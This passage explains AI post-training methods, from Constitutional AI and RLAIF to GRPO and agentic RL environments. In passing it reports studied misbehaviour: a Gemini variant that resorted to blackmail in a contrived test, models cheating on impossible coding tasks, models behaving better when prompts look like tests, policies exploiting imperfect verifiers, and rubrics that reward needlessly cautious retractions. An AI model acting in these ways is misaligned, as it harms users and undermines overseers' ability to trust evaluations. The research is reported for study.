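The process starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless, and with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these and a model wrote the rest. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The program then adds an instruction to identify what is harmful about that answer, and the model writes in its critique that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After a further instruction to rewrite the answer, the model advises against doing it.

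The program ran this cycle of critique and revision four times on each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models produced about equally harmless revisions without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

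They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep it helpful, they also trained it on the original model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. After this stage the model declined some harmful requests, so its responses included refusals that the judge could prefer.

Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate pretrained model compared them. This judge read the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and the answers, marked A and B, in a text that broke off where the letter of the better answer should come. The program read off the probabilities of the two letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. If A had a probability of 0.30 and B had 0.10, the label would be 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Labels of this kind, called soft labels, fit into the reward model's loss:

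L = −q × log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) × log σ(r_B − r_A)

where q is the label for A. The loss is lowest when the gap between the rewards is log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.10 for a label of 0.75. A hard label of 1 has no such resting point, because widening the gap always lowers the loss a little more. Soft labels gave much better results, which Bai and colleagues put down to the judge's probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

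The researchers also tried a judge model that reasoned step by step before choosing between two responses. The reasoning usually settled the choice before the model gave its answer letter, so the probabilities for the letters were close to 0 or 1. They restricted these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the ideal gap between the two responses' reward scores to at most 0.41. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

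Reinforcement learning then ran as it does in RLHF. Constitutional AI removed only the human labels for harm. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. The helpful model that wrote the first answers and the revisions had also been trained on human labels.

Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. The constitutional models were significantly less harmful than the models trained on human labels, not much less helpful, and almost never evasive. The version whose judge reasoned before judging was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

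However, the test was biased towards the new method. Its evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The workers who labelled the older training data had simply chosen the more harmless reply, which probably taught the older model to evade. New labels from people following the evaluators' instructions might have worked as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI judge was better than people.

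Too much training caused over-optimisation here as well. The policy could become too harsh or add stock reassurances to its answers. When a user asked whether white people are superior, its answer rejected the idea, then included the line "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

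### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee and colleagues directly compared training on AI labels with training on human labels, a comparison missing from Constitutional AI. They took answer pairs that people had already labelled, had a model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 was the judge and the smallest was the policy. Models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, so the researchers showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. People then compared the policies with each other and with a model that had only gone through SFT.

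| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, preferred to SFT | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring, preferred to SFT | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the table was statistically significant. For a third task, harmless dialogue, people rated each answer on its own and found 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. Both methods produced longer answers than SFT, but still outperformed it after a correction for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither showed a meaningful gain after that correction. Training on a mixture of human and AI labels did no better than training on human labels alone.

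With its best prompts, the judge agreed with people on 78% of pairs for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, which are presumably easier to judge, so the 78% is not directly comparable with the 73% to 77% human agreement that earlier researchers found on the same summary dataset. Asking the judge to reason first usually improved agreement. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped only with harmlessness, and eight examples cut agreement on summaries from 77% to 70%.

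The smallest judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, but people preferred the policy trained on its labels to SFT 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the largest judge. This would make sense if the smallest judge's errors were mostly random, because random errors largely cancel out when a reward model is trained on thousands of comparisons. Agreement with people is therefore an incomplete measure of a judge, since a judge with more errors, if they are random, can train a better policy than one with fewer errors that are consistently biased.

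The last row of the table comes from a variant that does without the reward model. The judge reads a single answer and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. The program takes the probability of each possible mark and computes the average:

s = sum over i from 1 to 10 of i × P(i)

If the judge gives a 7 a probability of 0.5, an 8 a probability of 0.3 and a 9 a probability of 0.2, the score is the weighted average, 7.7. Training rescaled this to 0.49 on a range from −1 to 1. The judge scores whatever the policy currently writes, so the reward doesn't become outdated as it does with a reward model fitted to early answers. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained in the usual way with the same small judge. However, the judge has to run on every rollout. In ordinary RLAIF it runs only during labelling, which makes a very large judge practical.

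A model can improve by training on its own feedback. In a dialogue task, the judge and the starting policy were identical copies of one model, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

### Written specifications and rubrics

In Constitutional AI, the principles appear in the instructions for revising and comparing answers. The policy learns from the results and never has to reason about the principles before it replies. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains the policy to reason through a written safety specification. The fine-tuning examples come from a model that has the specification in its prompt and refers to it while reasoning. Fine-tuning then omits the specification from the prompt, so the policy has to learn its content. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the specification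 scores the answers. A model trained this way might respond to the wifi request by recalling that the rules forbid breaking into other people's networks but allow help with one's own. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method improved behaviour in safety scenarios unlike those in training.

A specification covers many situations in general terms, while a rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain. A judge checks the answer against each point in the rubric. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no verifiable answer.

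Jagadeesh and colleagues give an example about curcumin, a compound in turmeric. A user is writing a blog post about curcumin for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The assistant has already cited a 2020 trial that the user can't find anywhere. The user now asks whether the study is real and wants only claims that are safe to publish. The rubric has four criteria, shortened in the table below. Suppose that each is worth a quarter of a point and that the policy samples four replies:

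- **Full correction:** it withdraws the claim, and explains that the better evidence concerns a different condition, ulcerative colitis, and that the studies of Crohn's are small.
- **Vague correction:** it withdraws the claim, then calls curcumin a proven help for bowel disease.
- **Bare retraction:** it withdraws the claim and stops.
- **New invention:** it cites another trial that doesn't exist.

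| Criterion | Full correction | Vague correction | Bare retraction | New invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly withdraws the claim | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Invents no sources or details | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sums up the evidence, separating the two diseases | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes only claims the user can check | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reward minus the average (0.56) | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.19 | −0.56 |

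Training makes the full correction more likely and the new invention less likely, as it should. It also makes the bare retraction more likely, although that reply gives the user almost nothing to publish. The retraction scores well because two of the criteria are prohibitions, which an answer that says very little can't break. Rubrics with many prohibitions therefore tend to reward caution. Doubling the weight of the evidence summary lowers the bare retraction's reward to 0.60, still above the new average of 0.50.

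A rubric also doesn't supply the facts needed to apply it. The second criterion depends on whether a trial exists, and a judge without a search tool may be as likely as the reader to mistake a nonexistent trial for a real one.

### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether rewarding good conduct in some situations improves it in others. Research on emergent misalignment had shown that bad conduct can spread this way. They defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious harm, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote conversations that each combined a trait with a domain. The researchers steered it toward hard cases, with conflicting interests or uncertain facts, where neither simply helping nor flatly refusing would be a good answer. Each conversation came with criteria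 like those in the curcumin example.

These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was OpenAI's standard data. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing power, but was trained only on the standard data. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406. The researchers then ran both models on 53 other evaluations, which had their own formats and grading and covered topics such as deception, cheating and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

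In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It scored 0.400, compared with the baseline's 0.136, on a test of whether models cheat when a coding task is impossible (a higher score means less cheating). A model whose trait conversations excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations. In their summary for OpenAI's blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the health result initially surprised them and partly inspired the study.

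As a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait rewards had produced significant gains on seven. Training on difficult conversations was therefore not enough without rewards for handling them well.

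More frequent refusals explain some of the gains but probably not most of them. The trait-trained model refused in 23.9% of its answers on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. When the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The model may also have learned to behave well when a prompt looks like a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of those sixteen, but its average gain on them was 3.6 points, much less than the 9.1 points across all 53. The 3.6-point gain is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

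The model also improved at tasks that the trait conversations did not target. It scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that the training doesn't damage other abilities. The gap could also come from chance differences between reinforcement learning runs, since the study's error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between runs. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the main result, because the model improved in several separate runs with trait rewards but not in the run with helpfulness rewards.

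Trait training also made the model harder to corrupt. A prompt telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser cut the average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144 for the baseline, but only from 0.455 to 0.336 for the trait-trained model. A prompt asking for careful advice affected both about equally. When the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model kept much more of its good behaviour outside medicine than a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, though ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

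OpenAI has not released its training data or environments. In December 2026, Samyani and Jozdien tried to replicate the work with public ones (*Beneficial Trait RL*). They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of 512 rollouts each and reproduced the core results. The model improved on the traits in domains it had not trained on, did better on separate alignment benchmarks, and resisted harmful persona prompts better. The effects were much weaker in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

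Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room for improvement. If newer models do have less room, trait training may help most with models that start out behaving fairly badly. So far, the strong results come from one company's models.

### Shared biases

In RLAIF, the judge may have the same faults as the model it trains. If a model consistently miscalculates the price of 12 pens at 3 for £2 as £6, a copy of it will probably mark that answer as correct. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify a judge's biases. They recommend treating the judgments of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

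*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the judge's score for a text was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave it. When judge and student were versions of the same model, these scores correlated at 0.98 or more with the student's own log-probabilities, so the reward mostly pushed the student to write what it was already most likely to write. A judge that applies a principle or a rubric has other grounds for its scores, and the dialogue model in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which improved by training on its own scores, shows that feedback can be useful even when judge and student share an origin. However, that experiment measured which answers people liked, and people can share a model's mistakes or overlook them.

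The most direct remedy is to keep some human labels. Liu, Shi and Sun point to recent work proving that, under certain conditions, developers can recover human preferences by combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones. Developers can also use a judge from a different model family, which is less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Hidden traits in a judge's scores

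Biases like a preference for long answers are visible in the text, but researchers have found that a model can also pick up traits from another model's writing when the text shows no sign of them. They call this subliminal learning. Engels and Nanda studied a related problem in a version of Gemini trained only with supervised fine-tuning (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026). The model got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both habits came largely from the teacher model that had written its training examples. Using a different teacher for certain small sets of prompts removed the habits, but deleting those prompts did not.

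In RLAIF the student trains on its own answers and receives only a score for each, so it doesn't imitate the judge's writing. Kim and Choi tested whether a judge's trait could still pass to the student through these scores. They used two small models as students, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and judged each with a copy of the same model. They gave the judge a preference for one animal, either with a system prompt ("You love elephants") or by fine-tuning. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers, which could not contain the animal's name, and the judge scored them. For comparison, a second student started from the same weights and trained under a judge that favoured another animal. After 80 steps, the researchers checked whether the two students' preferences had diverged.

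Kim and Choi tested 46 combinations of student, animals, type of list and type of judge. In 17 of them, the students moved significantly toward their judges' animals. The judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and for some animals they favoured larger or smaller numbers. These leanings made up at most about 4% of the judges' effect on the scores. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi gave both students the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. The students still changed as much overall, but the transfer disappeared.

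The effects were small. In the combinations with significant transfer, training shifted the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by roughly 2% to 18%. The students' actual answers changed in only two of the twelve combinations where the researchers sampled them, which could be chance. The researchers also tried judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. Transfer was significant at some point in seven of twelve combinations, but in two of those seven the student ended up further from the judge's trait. Where the students' choices about how to describe themselves moved toward the judge's, they moved by at most one percentage point.

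Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a different model. None of the 46 combinations showed a significant effect with a judge from the other family, nor did any of 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, some of them from the student's own family. Those judges also had preferences, but for different lists, and rewarding those lists didn't move the student's preference in the same direction. The tests could have missed small effects.

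A developer who trains a model with a copy of itself as the judge is therefore the most exposed to this transfer. Constitutional AI came fairly close to this setup, since its judge and policy came from the same series of pretrained models. But it trained a reward model on the judge's choices and varied the principles behind them, and nobody knows whether a hidden trait would survive those steps. Kim and Choi did not test judges that mark answers against written criteria. They suggest checking a judge before training by having it score a sample of the student's answers under opposite instructions, such as to love being harsh and to love being gentle. The developer can then measure whether the difference in scores would push the student toward either trait. In their experiments, this check identified the combinations that showed no transfer and the direction in which the others first moved.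 It can find only traits the developer thinks to test for.

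## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores each answer with a verifier, a program that checks it against a known result, a test or a rule. A friendly tone therefore can't rescue a wrong answer to the question about 12 pens. The objective is the one from RLHF, with the verifier v in place of the reward model:

maximise E[v(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

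In the simplest version, v is a fixed positive number for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named the method in *Tülu 3* (November 2024). They had planned to call it "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert explains that "ground truth" suits a maths problem with one right answer but not a programming task, where many programs can pass the same tests.

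*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, lists the advantages of scoring answers with a program instead of a reward model. A program gives the same answer the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run and isn't affected by flattery. It is also hard to game if the check measures the real goal, but policies do learn to exploit checks that measure it imperfectly. Unlike a reward model, a program also stays accurate as the policy changes. Checking whether an answer equals 8 works as well after ten thousand updates as before the first.

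### What a program can check

The simplest verifiers match answers. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to add up the prime numbers below 20 and put the result in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. The verifier uses a short search pattern to find the boxed number, then compares it with 77. Equal answers can be written differently, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Microsoft AI therefore checks some answers with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, and others with an AI judge that has the reference answer. A verifier can also miss a correct answer because of its format and give it a reward of 0. When Lambert and colleagues accepted three answer formats instead of one on MATH, a set of competition problems, some models' scores rose by up to 10 points.

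Developers usually check code with unit tests, which run the program on known inputs. A function that should return Fibonacci numbers has to give 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Most developers reward only a program that passes every test, but some give partial credit. Other verifiers check the form of a response, such as whether it stays within ten words or has exactly three paragraphs. When the model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, the verifier can check the result, such as whether a booking database now contains the right reservation.

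Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to check, and Microsoft AI found that grading them reliably would take a stronger AI judge. A third of the problems it collected for science and maths training asked for proofs, so it rewrote these as questions with a definite answer and dropped those it couldn't convert. It also converted most multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right letter.

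Reference answers are sometimes wrong as well. To find the errors, Microsoft AI looked at problems that its strongest solver rarely got right. It showed a judge the solver's most common answer and the reference answer, unlabeled and in random order. If the judge preferred the solver's answer, the company discarded the problem.

### OpenAI's o1 and Tülu 3

Researchers had rewarded language models for correct answers since at least 2022. According to Lambert, the early methods either did not scale very far or improved maths and coding at the expense of other abilities. The first public sign that the approach could work on a large scale was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published few details of the training, but it did publish a chart showing that o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students,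 rose steadily with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with the computing power used for each answer.

Two months later, Lambert and colleagues published a full recipe, with data and code. They built models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on Meta's Llama 3.1 and put RLVR last, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It therefore started from models that could already solve many of the problems. The 29,946 training prompts came from three sources:

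- **School maths:** 7,473 problems from the training set of GSM8K. The verifier takes the last number in the answer.
- **Competition maths:** 7,500 problems from the training set of MATH, with the three-format extraction.
- **Instructions with constraints:** 14,973 requests, each with a rule from the same list that the IFEval benchmark uses, and a checking function for each kind of rule.

A correct answer earned 10 points, and an answer that hit the length limit before finishing lost 10. The researchers trained the model with PPO. In trials on school maths, adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's gave noisier and worse results, so they used the verifier alone. They also tried starting from the fine-tuned model that had not yet gone through DPO. It reached the same training reward but had to move further from its starting point, and starting from the stronger DPO model usually gave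 better test scores.

The table gives the scores before and after RLVR.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Instructions with constraints (IFEval) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.7 → 68.2 | 83.3 → 83.1 | 86.6 → 87.0 |
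| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.1 | 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.4 → 55.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56.1 → 55.0 | 67.9 → 67.6 | no score |
| Varied hard reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 65.8 → 66.0 | 81.8 → 82.0 | 88.8 → 88.6 |
| Reading with reasoning (DROP) | 62.5 → 62.6 | 74.1 → 74.3 | no score |
| Python (HumanEval) | 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.4 → 92.4 | 97.2 → 95.9 |
| Python, more tests (HumanEval+) | 78.6 → 79.2 | 88.4 → 88.0 | 93.9 → 92.9 |
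| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.5 → 34.5 | 49.6 → 49.8 | 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |

The gains are small and mostly on the three kinds of task with verifiers. The largest is 7.4 points on MATH for the 405B model, but nearly half of that only made up for DPO, which had just lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9. The researchers chose which version of the 8B model to release by its scores on MATH and IFEval, which probably inflates both scores a little.

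Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all the tests usually fell. A maths verifier can't prevent this decline because it doesn't measure the model's performance on other tasks.

### GRPO step by step

In 2024, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less memory and computation than PPO because it replaces PPO's value function with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the group has eight answers to the pen question.

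1. **Sample:** the policy writes eight answers. Two end in £8 and six in other figures.
2. **Score:** the verifier gives the two right answers a reward of 1 and the others 0.
3. **Subtract the mean:** the average reward is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. **Divide by the standard deviation:** this is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean, here √0.1875, or 0.433. Right answers get 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58.
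5. **Update:** these numbers serve as the advantage A in PPO's clipped objective. Every token of a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token of a wrong answer gets −0.58.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantages always add up to zero. Here the two right answers contribute 3.46 and the six wrong ones −3.46. If p is the share of right answers, the standard deviation of rewards of 0 and 1 is √(p(1 − p)), so a right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage:

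| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training with fewer networks saves a lot of memory. InstructGPT's training needed four networks, and Tülu 3's needed three because a verifier replaced the reward model. GRPO also removes the value function. Microsoft AI's version has no KL penalty either, so it doesn't need a reference policy, and the policy is the only network needed when a program computes the reward. This approach requires more sampling, however, and Microsoft AI generates 128 answers to each training problem.

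### Groups that are all right or all wrong

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. The standard deviation is then 0, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Such groups are common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 has a 92% chance of containing no right answer, and a group of 128 still has a 28% chance. As the policy improves, more of the easy problems produce groups with no wrong answers, while the hardest still often produce groups with no right ones, so a fixed set of problems gradually becomes less useful.

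Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University proposed a remedy in 2025 as part of DAPO, a set of changes to GRPO. DAPO discards uniform groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. Microsoft AI saves computing power by first sampling 16 answers to each problem. If between 5% and 80% are right, it generates 112 more, and it trains on the group only if between 10% and 80% of all 128 are right. Problems that the policy almost never solves therefore contribute nothing at first, but they can contribute later if training on easier problems helps the policy solve them more often.

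### The length and difficulty biases

The original version of GRPO averages the objective over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group. It therefore penalises a wrong answer less per token if the answer is longer. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing the advantage by the length gives −0.0058 per token for the short answer and −0.00058 for the long one. For right answers, the same averaging reinforces each token more if the answer is shorter. Zichen Liu and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and argued that it makes wrong answers grow longer during training.

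Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the length of each answer. DAPO averages the objective over all the tokens in the group, and Microsoft AI averages it over the whole training batch. With any of these changes, a token in the 1,000-token answer counts as much as one in the 100-token answer.

The second bias comes from step 4. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage in a group by a factor that depends on how hard the problem is. The factor is 2 when half the answers are right, 3.0 when one in 8 is right, and 11.4 when one in 128 is. The division therefore gives more weight to very hard and very easy problems. This might be useful on a hard problem, where a correct answer is rare and worth learning from. But it also gives the same extra weight to a single wrong answer on an easy problem, which may be a careless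 slip or a fault in the verifier.

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the two right answers on the pen question get 0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. Microsoft AI keeps the division, but for rewards of 0 and 1, its filter on problem difficulty limits the factor to between 2 and 3.3, which removes most of the bias.

### Keeping the answers varied

GRPO needs answers that differ, but training on correctness tends to make the policy settle on one way of solving a problem. PPO's clipping contributes to this because it limits how much a token's probability can rise in proportion to its current value. With the usual ε of 0.2, one batch can raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. An unusual first step in a solution therefore takes many updates to become common, even if it works. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit and keeps the lower one unchanged.

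Microsoft AI found the upper limit hard to set, because answers became uniform if it was too low and chaotic if it was too high. The company now adjusts the limit after every step, according to the entropy (unpredictability) of the policy's tokens. It raises the limit when entropy is below the target of 0.3 nats and lowers it when entropy is above the target. The limit varies between 2.5 and 5 times the old probability, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.025 to 0.05 in one batch.

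The company also capped the probability ratio at 50 when earlier steps had moved a token's probability the wrong way, a case that PPO leaves unclipped. In very long runs, such tokens occasionally produced huge gradients that wrecked the training, and the cap made such gradients less frequent.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Tülu 3 used RLVR to refine a nearly finished assistant. In January 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek reported using it on a base model. They applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They used a short prompt to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

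Two rules determined the reward. One scored accuracy, by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the correct answer or by running a program against tests. The other scored format, by checking that the reasoning was inside its tags. The researchers left out reward models because they expected the policy to exploit them over such a long training run.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 21. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. This was a far larger improvement than any in Tülu 3. Both projects used the same basic kind of reward, but DeepSeek started from a stronger base model, rather than an assistant that had already learned to answer briefly, and trained it for much longer. Lambert notes that several sources found this training viable only with leading models from about 2024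 onwards, which suggests that the base model must already be fairly capable. Researchers still dispute how much of the gain is new ability.

The model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither rule rewarded length. The model began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, which helps on hard problems. GRPO's length bias may also have contributed, so the growth may not all reflect better reasoning. Lambert contrasts this growth with early RLHF, where answers got longer but improved little. In reasoning models, more tokens per answer tend to go with better results.

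R1-Zero also mixed languages, often English and Chinese, within one piece of reasoning, and its output was hard to read. The reward did not discourage this, because a verifier that checks the final number does not check the language of the steps before it. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, added supervised training stages and a reward for using one language.

Microsoft AI met the same problem in its own training. Foreign words in the reasoning also coincided with numerical trouble that made training unstable. Its reward for science and maths therefore has three parts:

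R = (task reward) + 0.5 × (language reward) − 0.25 × (length penalty)

The language reward starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 for each non-English word, so 40 such words lower the total reward by 0.1. The length penalty is the share of the policy's answers to that problem that are correct, multiplied by the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. If the policy solves a problem 80% of the time, an answer half the maximum length loses 0.1. If it solves the problem 10% of the time, an answer of the same length loses only 0.0125, so long reasoning is penalized less on the problems most likely to need it. The company raised the maximum length in stages from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 and dropped the length penalty in the last stage.

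RLVR soon spread to smaller models and to models that don't reason at length. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. They used RLVR on maths and programming tasks to refine two versions of it, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly.

### From single answers to tasks with tools

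A maths problem takes one answer, but fixing a fault in a large program requires reading files, making changes, running tests and trying again. To train a model on such work, developers build environments, each with a task, a set of tools and a verifier. In Microsoft AI's version, the model writes some reasoning and a command, a program executes the command in an isolated container, and the output is added to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model stops issuing commands or reaches its limit on steps, text or time, and the graders score the rollout only after that.

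Most of the work is in building the environments. For software engineering, Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from the public site GitHub. It kept the roughly 4.87 million that people had accepted and that changed fewer than 15 files, included tests and came with a description of the problem. An AI agent then tried to reconstruct the software as it stood before each change, and succeeded for 2.08 million.

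To build the verifier, Microsoft AI ran the project's tests before and after the human programmer's fix. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it show whether a model has solved the problem, and tests that passed both times show whether it has broken anything else. Microsoft AI then confirmed over repeated runs that each environment consistently rejected an empty solution and accepted the human one. In the end, 265,617 tasks remained, 5.5% of the candidates.

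Even then, many tasks were unfair. Some descriptions were little more than "fix things", while the hidden tests checked for one particular behaviour, so a model could only guess. An AI agent compared the descriptions with the tests and rewrote the poor descriptions. The reward is automatic, but people and models have to make many judgments before it is meaningful.

Other environments simulate services such as travel booking and stock control, often with more than 50 tools. Microsoft AI had language models generate over 150 of these environments, with 130,000 tasks. Some tasks need no tools, to discourage unnecessary tool calls. The company combined these environments with maths and science problems in training, which made the training more stable and improved the model's use of tools. Practice with tools did not affect the model's performance in maths.

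These tasks take much longer than a maths problem. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of training. A turn is one round of writing by the model, usually followed by the result of a command.

| Type of task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
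| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Lambert estimates that the longest of these rollouts probably contain millions of tokens, more than many models can process at once. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for example, a whole rollout has to fit into 262,144 tokens. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that, for longer tasks, developers can shorten long outputs, such as error messages, or have the model summarise its earlier steps. The model can also save notes and retrieve them with a tool.

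Another difficulty is that the policy that produced a slow rollout is out of date by the time the rollout finishes. While one agent works for an hour and a half, the training program finishes many shorter rollouts and updates the policy. Microsoft AI discards any rollout from a policy more than 40 updates old. The longest rollouts tend to come from the hardest problems, so this rule can remove some of the most informative attempts. The company also lowered the learning rate slightly for long rollouts, so that the policy changed less while they ran.

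### Assigning credit over hundreds of steps

A software engineering rollout with 249 turns still gets a single score at the end, and Microsoft AI gives every token in every turn the same advantage. If an agent deletes a necessary file in turn 40, restores it in turn 60 and then solves the task, training makes the deletion more likely, along with the restoration and the solution.

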